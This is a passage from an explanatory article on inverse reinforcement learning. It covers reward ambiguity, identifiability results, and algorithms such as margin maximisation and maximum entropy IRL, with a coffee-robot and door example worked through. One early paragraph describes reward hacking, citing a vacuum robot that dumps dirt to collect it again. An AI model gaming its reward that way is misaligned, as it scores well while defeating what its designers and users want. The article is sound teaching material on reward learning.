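# Human preference as a tiebreaker among reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

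## What are inverse reinforcement learning and a preference tiebreaker?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a person's goals from their recorded behaviour. An IRL algorithm takes in demonstrations, which are records of someone doing a task, and returns a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The demonstrated behaviour should earn a high total under this function. Usually a great many reward functions meet that condition, and the demonstrations alone are not enough to choose among them. One remedy is to ask people which of two courses of behaviour is better and use their answers to choose, making human preference a tiebreaker among reward functions. A few researchers at the University of Colorado use "tiebreaker" in another sense, as part of a definition of preference itself.

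### Decisions, returns and regret

The usual setting for these methods is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of decisions that follow one another in an uncertain world. A household robot makes a convenient example. The robot carries a cup of coffee to a desk across a floor of square tiles. The desk stands four tiles straight ahead, and a narrow rug covers the second and third tiles on the way. In the form that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use, the MDP consists of:

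- a set of states, here the tiles on which the robot can stand, with a rule for where it starts;
- a set of actions, here one move forward, back, left or right;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state (a wheel might slip one time in ten and leave the robot where it was);
- a reward function, here −1 for every move, a further −2 for a move onto a rug tile, and +10 for reaching the desk;
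- a discount rate, written γ, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It gives, for each state, either a single action or a probability for every action. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its total reward after discounting:

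$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. In their textbook Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the two extremes. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ at 1 all future rewards count equally. A value below 1 also keeps the total finite when a task has no end. At γ = 0.9, the ten points for reaching the desk on the sixth move add only about 5.9 to the return.

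If the wheels never slip, the robot's main options compare as follows.

| Route | Moves | Rug tiles | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Round the rug, window side | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.22 |
| Round the rug, wall side | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.22 |

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. This room has several, because both routes around the rug earn the same return. A policy's regret is the difference between an optimal policy's expected return and its own. Without discounting, going around the rug earns 4 and driving across it earns 2, so driving across has a regret of 4 − 2 = 2.

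Regret is always calculated from the true reward, even if the robot was trained on a different one. Suppose the designer forgets the rug and includes only the penalty for moving and the reward for arriving. The direct route now scores 6 and the detour 4, so the robot learns to cross the rug. This behavior is optimal under the designer's reward, but it still loses two points per trip under the reward the household cares about.

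### Running the problem backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy with a high return, whereas IRL starts from behaviour and searches for the reward. Control theorists posed a version of this question in the 1960s as inverse optimal control. The machine-learning version goes back to a short conference paper by Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit that paper with observing that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and proposed three ways of choosing from it. Two of the algorithms assume that the whole policy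 is known, and the third works from a finite number of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to teach a machine a skill by example and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

Economists independently came to much the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures together. To predict how car buyers would respond to a tax that has never existed, an economist estimates the buyers' preferences and computes what people with those preferences would do, because simply extrapolating from past purchases is not enough.

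One of the two main reasons for wanting such a method was that reward functions are hard to write down. Most tasks don't come with a score, as board games and video games do, and the user often has only an implicit understanding of what the task is (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*). For example, no obvious formula would reward a robot for scrambling an egg well. A plausible formula can also go badly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) mentions a vacuum robot that earns reward for the dirt it picks up, and so can raise its score by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on the reward it was given but fails to do what the designer wanted.

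The other reason to learn a reward is that it can be reused. The direct alternative to IRL is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two using a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert drive. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't tell the robot what to do at a junction the expert never visited. An IRL algorithm can instead infer that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can apply that anywhere in the city. A reward can also remain useful in a different body or environment where a copied policy would fail, since the best actions for the expert may not be the best for a machine with different wheels or arms. Ng and Russell called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable"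 definition of a task, as quoted in The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans*.

Such reuse has since happened on a large scale. Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust report that this improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent and that it is, to the best of their knowledge, the largest published real-world use of IRL. In the early to mid 2010s, people also expected IRL to be one of the techniques for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their users intend, according to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective on the forum LessWrong.

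### Two models of what people do

Inference from behaviour needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward. The simplest one is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Then a single careless step onto the rug would rule out every reward function that makes the rug costly, which is too harsh a verdict on one slip. Most work therefore uses a softer assumption, the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better actions with higher probability but do not always choose the best. In the version that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

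$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta A(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of the action, which is the expected return from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards, minus the expected return from acting optimally throughout. The best action has zero advantage, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost never errs.

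Suppose a person steers the robot by remote control and has reached the bare tile just in front of the rug. Without discounting, a step to the left or right leaves 5 points to collect, while a step forward onto the rug or a step back leaves 3. The four advantages are therefore 0, 0, −2 and −2. With β = 1 the exponentials are 1, 1, 0.135 and 0.135, so the model gives each sidestep a probability of 44 per cent and the step onto the rug a probability of 6 per cent. With β = 3 the probability of stepping onto the rug falls to about one in eight hundred.

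The formula has more than one justification. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from satisficing, which means settling for a result that is good enough. If all we know about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the prediction that assumes the least beyond that, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. Economists reach a very similar formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the decision maker makes no mistakes but acts partly on information that the observer cannot see, and so looks random from outside. Both explanations can fit the same data, so the data may not show whether an odd choice was an error.

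Demonstrations also have a practical drawback, which is that somebody has to be able to give them. Judging a result is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues make this an explicit assumption of their research programme, for many tasks though not for all: checking the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than answering it. A comparison asks only for such a judgement. A person looks at two trajectories and names the better one. The standard model of the answer carries the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, and makes the chance of preferring trajectory 1 a logistic function of the difference in return:

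$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta (G_1 - G_2)\big)}$$

With β = 1, the probability of preferring the detour (return 4) to the route across the rug (return 2) is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent, so about one answer in eight would wrongly favour the rug route. The two detours have equal returns, so the probability of preferring either one to the other is exactly one half.

The Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann model with two options. Jeon and colleagues build on this by treating every kind of human feedback as an approximately rational choice from some set. The set is explicit in a comparison, because the person sees both trajectories, but in a demonstration the analyst has to assume that the person chose from all the trajectories they could have produced. A wrong guess about that set can make the inference wrong. For example, if a visitor doesn't know that the floor continues behind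 the sofa, the analyst would be mistaken to infer that they rejected that route. Once both kinds of data have a probability under each candidate reward function, Bayes' rule can combine them, raising the weight of reward functions that made the observed choices likely and lowering the weight of the rest.

### Two meanings of "tiebreaker"

In the more common arrangement, comparisons select among candidate reward functions. Suppose the person has demonstrated the detour, and two candidates remain, one that subtracts 2 points for each rug tile and one that subtracts 20. A demonstrator who never errs goes round the rug under both, so more demonstrations from the same starting tile can't distinguish them. The person then compares two recordings, one of the robot crossing the rug and one of it taking a fourteen-move loop through the hallway. Crossing scores 6 points higher under the 2-point penalty,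 while the loop scores 30 points higher under the 20-point penalty. If the two candidates started out equally likely, a single answer in favour of the loop raises the probability of the 20-point penalty above 99 per cent under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. Some comparisons leave other parts of the reward unresolved. In a similar rug-and-goal example, Jeon and colleagues show that comparing two routes that both reach the goal can rule out rewards that favour the rug, but gives no information about the value of the goal.

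Researchers usually describe this approach as learning from demonstrations and preferences together, and mostly do not use the word "tiebreaker". Skalse and colleagues list several such methods and give one motive for them, which is that different sources may provide complementary information and so remove some of the ambiguity. A strict tiebreaker only chooses among rewards that already explain the demonstrations, known as the feasible set. Joint inference treats both kinds of data as evidence, so enough comparisons can overturn a conclusion drawn from the demonstrations.

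The Colorado work defines a preference as a tiebreaker. Tripathi, Cao and Hayes, in *Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning*, hold that preference exists only where the task's own reward rates several options as equal, or where the person regards them as equal. Someone who always steers round the rug on the window side has a preference in this sense, because the wall side earns just as much. Here two actions tie under one known reward, whereas in the selection methods two reward functions tie under one body of evidence. The definition also doesn't require anyone to answer a question about two recordings. Tripathi (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, a master's thesis that builds on the definition, assumes that people demonstrate what they prefer, and uses IRL to recover the reward behind it.

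## Why do many reward functions explain the same demonstrations?

Every morning, a person leaves a hallway that has three doors, and always takes door A. Both reward functions in this table explain the habit, since each gives door A the highest reward.

| Reward function | Door A | Door B | Door C | Best door when A is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "C is dangerous" | 10 | 5 | −100 | B |
| "B is dangerous" | 10 | −100 | 5 | C |

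While door A works, a robot acting for this person can use either function. On the day door A sticks, a robot with the wrong function loses 100 when it could have gained 5, a regret of 105. Watching for more mornings doesn't help, because the person never tries the other two doors. The table could have many more rows, because any values below 10 for B and C would fit the demonstrations.

### The condition for a fitting reward

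Ng and Russell's description of the feasible set, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and that the reward depends only on the state. Let $a_1$ stand for whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state. A reward function $R$ makes the demonstrator optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

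The symbols mean the following:

- $R$ is a column of numbers, one for each state.
- $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ are matrices with one row per state, and each row gives the chances of the next states after that action.
- $\gamma$ is the discount rate, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged.
- $\succeq 0$ means that every entry of the result is at least zero.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the definition of an optimal action. Let $V$ be the expected return from each state when following the demonstrator. It equals the reward in the present state plus the discounted expected value of the next one, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, and solving for $V$ gives $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. Someone who takes action $a$ once and then follows the demonstrator expects to earn $R + \gamma P_a V$, which cannot exceed $V$ if the demonstrator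 is optimal. The present reward is the same for every action, so it cancels, leaving $P_{a_1}V \succeq P_aV$. This means the demonstrated action must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action does.

The door example has five states: the hallway, a room behind each door, and an exit that all three rooms lead to. The agent has a real choice only in the hallway, so the condition reduces to $R_A \ge R_B$ and $R_A \ge R_C$. These two inequalities are the only constraints on the five rewards, and neither sets a lower bound on $R_B$ or $R_C$.

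The reward $R = 0$ always passes, because the left-hand side is then zero for any behaviour and every policy is optimal. Any other constant reward passes too, since all next states are then equally valuable. Finding one reward that fits is therefore trivial, and *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) aims to recover the whole feasible set instead.

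### Changes that leave behaviour the same

One can also describe the feasible set by the changes to the true reward that leave the person's behaviour the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't affect an optimal demonstrator, because the ranking of policies stays the same. Doubling the rewards makes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's mistakes rarer, but an observer could detect the doubling only if they knew β, since doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same probabilities.

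Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose a potential Φ, which gives a number to every state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent collects an amount on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, with the discount rate set so that the two cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. Take the coffee robot with γ = 0.9 and wheels that never slip, and give each rug tile a potential of 5 and all other tiles a potential of 0. On the route straight across the rug, the rewards become:

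| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| To the bare tile before the rug | −1 | −1 |
| Onto the rug | −3 | −3 + 4.5 = 1.5 |
| To the second rug tile | −3 | −3 + 4.5 − 5 = −3.5 |
| Off the rug, to the desk | 9 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Return at γ = 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The return is the same as before, even though someone who looked only at the second row would conclude that the household likes the robot to drive onto its rug. The detour never touches the rug, so it still earns 1.22 and is still the better route. If the starting tile also had a potential, all returns from there would shift by the same amount, as Skalse and colleagues show, and the ranking would still not change.

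Suppose a room has 100 tiles and four actions, and the reward depends on both the tile and the action. The reward then consists of 400 numbers, but the person's action probabilities supply only 300, because the four probabilities on each tile must add up to one. The 100 numbers left undetermined, one per tile, are the potential. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this as a theorem for people who act somewhat randomly, showing that for any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

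An extreme case is a reward that only records the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the observed action probabilities, $\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, is a reward function that fits such a person perfectly. It is a shaped version of the true reward, with the person's own value function as the potential.

The third change, which Skalse and colleagues named S′-redistribution (S′ stands for the next state), applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads. It moves reward from one possible outcome of an action to another without altering the average. Suppose the wheels slip one time in ten. Driving from the bare tile onto the rug earns −3 if the robot gets there and −1 if it slips and stays put, which averages −2.8. A reward of 0 for getting there and −28 for slipping also averages −2.8. A person who plans by expected return would steer the same way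 under both. The reward for a transition that can never happen can take any value, since it doesn't enter any average.

### How much each kind of demonstrator reveals

Skalse and colleagues put these observations into one framework. A data source is a function $f$ that turns the true reward into data, such as the policy of an optimal demonstrator. It divides all reward functions into groups, with two rewards in the same group if they give the same data. Even unlimited data can only identify the group. An application is a function $g$ that turns a reward into whatever the designer needs, such as a policy for the robot, and it divides the rewards into groups in the same way. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

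$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for all pairs of rewards. In the hallway, both rewards in the table give the same data. They also agree on the best door when all three work, so that application tolerates the ambiguity. An application that needs the best door when A is stuck does not.

If a quantity doesn't uniquely determine the reward, nothing computed from it alone can narrow the reward down further. An action's expected return determines the reward only up to S′-redistribution. All three standard models of a demonstrator derive behavior from such expected returns, so under these models, demonstrations can't identify the reward more precisely than that.

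Two of these models are the optimal demonstrator and the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the person maximises the return plus a bonus for random choices, measured by the entropy of the action probabilities. This model resembles the Boltzmann-rational one, except that the person accounts for the randomness of their own later choices. Skalse and colleagues proved the following for a known environment and a known β.

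| Demonstrator | Changes to the reward that unlimited data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal, taking each of the best actions some of the time | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |

The entry for the optimal demonstrator covers far more than the other two. One may assign any value Ψ(s) to each state and then choose any reward $R_2$ for which

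$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality for exactly the actions that were optimal before. Every other action must fall short, but by how much is open. This is why B and C could take any value below 10.

So a demonstrator who makes mistakes in the way the observer assumes reveals more about their reward than one who never makes any. If the person in the hallway is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and C is the dangerous door, they take door B by mistake on about 7 mornings in 1,000 and practically never take C. If B is the dangerous door, they take C whenever they make a mistake. An observer with a few years of records could tell the two rewards apart.

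But the theorems assume unlimited data. A person for whom door C is worth −50 would open it about once in $10^{26}$ mornings, so no one could collect enough records to distinguish −50 from −100. The theorems also assume that errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues note that errors in human demonstrations rarely do.

Observers usually see trajectories, not a whole policy, which adds to the ambiguity. Trajectories carry no information about rewards in states that nobody can reach. An optimal demonstrator also avoids many states they could reach, and the rewards there could be almost anything, as long as leaving the usual path would not increase the total reward.

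Results for rewards of different forms can look contradictory. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, while Cao, Cohen and Szpruch let it depend on the state and the action. S′-redistribution arises only when the reward may also depend on the next state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on potential shaping to very general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones. Within one environment, the demonstrations of a person whose objective includes an entropy bonus determine the reward up to potential shaping and events that have probability zero.

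### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity does no harm if the robot needs only a good policy for the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues found that unlimited data from any of the three demonstrators are enough to compute an optimal policy there. In that case, the robot may hardly need the reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) remark in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that faces the same task repeatedly can watch once and imitate. Skalse and Abate likewise say that the inferred reward must match the person's real intentions when the goal is to find out what the person wants, but not when the goal is imitation.

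An error in the learned reward may not affect the robot's behavior until the environment changes. Suppose somebody repairs the robot's wheels so that they no longer slip. A robot that learned "0 for getting onto the rug, −28 for slipping" now incurs no penalty for driving onto the rug. Under its learned reward, at γ = 0.9, the route across the rug earns 3.13 and the detour earns 1.22, so the robot crosses. Under the household's reward, crossing earns 0.43, a regret of 0.79 per trip.

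Skalse and colleagues considered arbitrary target values for the expected reward of each action in the new environment. They proved that, whatever the targets, some reward function fits the training data as well as the true one and meets the target for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. If most actions have changed in this way, the data put almost no limit on what the robot will pursue. The theorem is a worst-case result because it shows only that such a reward function exists, not that an algorithm would choose it. It also relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

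Potential shaping causes a similar problem when rewards depend only on state and action, even though there is then nothing to redistribute. The shaping term becomes an average over next states, so it depends on the old environment's transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust show that two rewards that agree in one environment because they differ only by such a term can lead to different behaviour once those probabilities change. For example, in the hallway with β = 1, the reward that copies the person's behaviour is about −0.007 for trying door A and about −5 for door B. When A sticks, each push leaves the robot in the hallway with a penalty of only about 0.007, so it keeps pushing.

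Different candidate rewards can still lead to the same choice after a change. For example, if door C sticks and A still works, A remains the best choice under both rewards in the table. Rawat and Rust cite work in economics showing that certain predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits the data. A designer who knows in advance which changes to expect can therefore check whether the remaining candidates would lead to different choices after those changes.

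The layout of the training environment also limits what feedback can determine about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of rug tiles crossed. Feedback from one environment can only determine the weights along directions in which the possible trajectories differ. If all routes through a room cross two rug tiles, even unlimited, idealised feedback from that room can't determine the weight on rug tiles. In the paper's example of two environments, a reward learned in one works in both, but a reward learned in the other can fail in the first. The same dependence on layout appeared across 200 randomly generated layouts.

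### Watching the person in several environments

The direct remedy in the hallway example is to lock door A and see what the person does. Amin and Singh generalised this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They distinguished two kinds of ambiguity. No experiment can remove representational ambiguity, which they regarded as largely superficial. For example, adding 3 points to the reward of every state changes no decision in any environment. Experimental ambiguity comes from having observed too few environments, and they showed that choosing the right environments eliminates it.

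"Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives rates for learning a person's hidden reward from their behaviour across tasks. The hidden reward θ, such as a general concern for safety, stays the same in every task. Each task adds its own reward, which the agent knows, and the person acts optimally for the sum. Two hidden rewards lead to the same behaviour in all such tasks only if they differ by a constant. The agent can even determine the scale of θ, because the person has to trade θ off against a task reward of known size.

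If the agent may design the tasks, it can find θ by a kind of binary search:

1. It sets up a world in which every state offers two actions, staying there or leaving for good to a reference state worth 0.
2. It adds a known task reward to each state and sees where the person stays. Staying means that the hidden reward plus the task reward is at least zero, and leaving means that it is at most zero.
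3. It adjusts the task rewards and repeats, which halves the range of possible values for each state every time.

Each demonstration covers all the states at once. If every hidden reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. Few real settings would allow this, since the agent must be able to change the environment at will and the person must behave optimally in every version.

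Amin and colleagues also analysed the case in which the agent cannot choose its tasks. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at the centre. Each demonstration cuts away about half of the ellipsoid. If the reward has $d$ unknown numbers, the agent makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$ such mistakes, whatever tasks it is given. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of $d \log(1/\epsilon)$. The agent may never identify the reward, for instance if the tasks are all alike, but then it doesn't need to. However, the person must review every proposed policy, and the agent learns only after making, or at least proposing, a mistake.

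*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers a demonstrator who acts with some randomness because their objective includes an entropy bonus. The paper proves that one can recover this person's reward up to a constant by observing them pursue the same reward under two different discount rates or in two sufficiently different environments.

The rug example shows why a second discount rate helps. If the rug tiles have a potential of −20 and the shaping is computed for γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is indistinguishable from the true one at that rate. At γ = 1, the amounts that shaping adds and subtracts along the route no longer cancel. The shaped reward then gives 6 points to the route across the rug and 4 to the detour, while the true reward gives 2 and 4. If a person still takes the detour when they don't discount at all, their choice rules out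 the shaped reward.

"Sufficiently different" has a precise meaning. A false reward escapes detection only if it is a shaped version of the true one in both environments, with a potential Φ in one and possibly another potential Ψ in the other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) spells this out. Identification fails if, apart from trivial cases, potentials exist for which

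$$\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[\Phi(S') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s) = \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[\Psi(S') \mid s,a] - \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action. The subscripts refer to the two environments. Constant potentials always solve the equation, which is why a constant always remains undetermined. Anyone who knows both sets of transition probabilities can check for other solutions with linear algebra.

Some differences between environments don't help identify the reward function. Suppose the state includes the room temperature, and nothing the person does affects it in either house where we observe them. Their behaviour then carries no information about whether they like warmth, so the equation has a solution for every possible temperature preference, however much the two houses differ in other ways. This ambiguity is harmless unless the robot can control the temperature.

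A single environment can sometimes be enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the person works to a deadline and the reward doesn't change over time. Cao and colleagues give conditions for this that generalise a result of Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021). In one version, moves have no element of chance, every tile can be reached from every other, and the layout doesn't limit returns to a tile to multiples of some fixed number of moves, as happens when a chess piece must change square colour with each move and so can return only after an even number. The argument works backwards from the deadline. On the last move, a bonus for being on the current tile can't affect the choice of action, so the demonstrations can't reveal it. One move earlier, a bonus on just one neighbouring tile would attract the person, so an undetectable bonus must be equal on all tiles within one move. With two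 further moves to go, it must be equal on all tiles exactly two moves away, and so on. Given enough time, the person could be on any tile, so a bonus is undetectable only if it is the same on every tile.

Using several environments takes more resources than using one, and Rawat and Rust call such experiments a luxury. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose environments so that few demonstrations are enough. Earlier work had found empirically that designed environments give more transferable rewards than random ones. The paper presents what are, to its authors' knowledge, the first algorithms for this choice with guarantees on the number of demonstrations.

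### Learning from people who do the task badly

A second demonstrator can sometimes replace a second environment. Suppose an apprentice always uses door B, and we know that B is worth at most 20 points less than the best door. Door A is worth 10, so B must be worth at least −10. This rules out the reward function under which B is dangerous, without locking any doors.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, develop this into a general method that works even if none of the demonstrators is good. Each demonstrator has a declared upper bound on their regret, and the method keeps the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their bound. Each function's rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, because a regret bound means little if the rewards can be rescaled freely.

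Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. It is guaranteed to shrink the set if the new bound is smaller than the share of discounted time the new demonstrator spends on previously unvisited state–action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends a fifth of their discounted time on other pairs, a bound below 0.2/50 = 0.004 guarantees that the set shrinks.

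Kim and colleagues also give two conditions, either of which ensures that the truly optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under the remaining rewards. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has small bounds. Under the second, all the demonstrators can be poor, but for each seriously wrong reward there must be one whose record conflicts with it and whose bound is nearly exact, because a loose bound excludes few rewards.

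They tested the second condition on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The score was the regret of the truly optimal behaviour under the learned reward, where 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method, which fitted one reward to the pooled data, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a smaller test with a language model and five arithmetic tools, each demonstrator could use one tool correctly. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one in 70 per cent of cases on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum-entropy method.

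These guarantees apply only to the environment of the demonstrations, so the reward may not transfer to another one. A reward that gives every state and action the same number also passes every test, so the method needs another rule to avoid selecting it. Choosing the bounds is a bigger difficulty, because in practice nobody may know how far a demonstrator falls short, and a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

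## How do algorithms pick one reward without asking anyone?

Most IRL algorithms return a single reward function without new data from a second environment, a second discount rate or extra demonstrators. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that the most popular methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the true reward. The inventors of these methods mostly wanted to imitate a demonstrator in the same environment, where the choice of reward hardly matters.

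In the hallway example, the choice matters when door A sticks. Suppose the person can then also wait for a locksmith, which has a known value of −10. A robot that waits has a regret of 15 whether B or C is the dangerous door, compared with 105 if it opens the dangerous one.

### Wide margins and small numbers

Ng and Russell's condition for a fitting reward only requires the demonstrated action to be at least as good as every other. Among the rewards that meet it, they prefer those under which any single deviation from the demonstration costs a lot. When the whole policy is known, their algorithm maximises

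$$\sum_{s}\min_{a\neq a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big]_s-\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1$$

subject to that condition and to a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of any reward. The bracket measures how much value the person would lose by taking action $a$ once in state $s$. The minimum picks out the next-best action, and the sum adds up these gaps over all states. The last term adds up the absolute sizes of all the rewards and charges λ for each point. It favours reward functions that are zero in most states, since Ng and Russell regarded these as simpler explanations.

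In the hallway, the only gap that counts is the one between $R_A$ and the larger of $R_B$ and $R_C$. With $R_{\max}=10$, the result depends on λ:

| λ | Door A | Door B | Door C |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| between 0.5 and 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ng and Russell suggested setting λ just below the point where all rewards become zero, which here gives doors A, B and C rewards of 10, 0 and 0. But B and C receive the same value in every row, so the rule doesn't help choose between them when A sticks. It also exaggerates preferences, because the algorithm returns the widest gap that the limit and the penalty allow even if the person likes door B almost as much as door A. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe margin maximisation as a heuristic with little justification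 outside imitation.

### Matching what the person does on average

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, found a way to imitate without settling the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. The return of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists how much of each feature the policy collects on average, after discounting. If the robot's list is within ε of the person's and the weights have length at most 1, the two returns differ by at most ε, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm works as follows:

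1. It finds the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. It computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection.
3. It stops when the margin falls below ε, and then mixes the collected policies so that the averages match.

The guarantee covers every reward of the assumed form, but only for features on the list and only in the environment of the demonstrations. If the list for the coffee robot contains moves, rug tiles and deliveries, the window-side and wall-side detours have identical counts. The robot may use either, even if the person has never gone along the wall. Behaviour can also differ when the averages match. A robot that crosses the whole rug on every second trip has the same average rug count as a person who steps on one rug tile every time.

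Since many mixtures of behaviour match the same averages, Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread. It builds in no pattern beyond the averages themselves. If moves have no element of chance, the probability of a trajectory τ with feature counts $f(\tau)$ is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{\exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau')\big)}$$

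The algorithm chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It raises a feature's weight when the person collects more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers it when the person collects less.

This procedure determines a single distribution over behaviour, but not a single reward. Suppose every trajectory, recorded or modelled, ends with one delivery to the desk. The number of deliveries in the model then always matches the number in the demonstrations, so the algorithm never changes the delivery weight from the value the programmer gave it. If that value is zero and each move is penalised, a robot that later gets the option of staying put will never set off. If the person never touches the rug, a larger rug penalty always makes the demonstrations a little more probable, so the final penalty depends on when the optimiser stops or on an added term that keeps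 weights small.

In both cases the software breaks the tie. Lazzati and Metelli make the same point about maximum-entropy methods in general, in which the inner optimisation chooses among rewards that fit equally well. They add that this became a practical problem once researchers tried to use learned rewards elsewhere, as Finn, Levine and Abbeel did in 2016 by moving one to a new environment.

### Letting a prior decide

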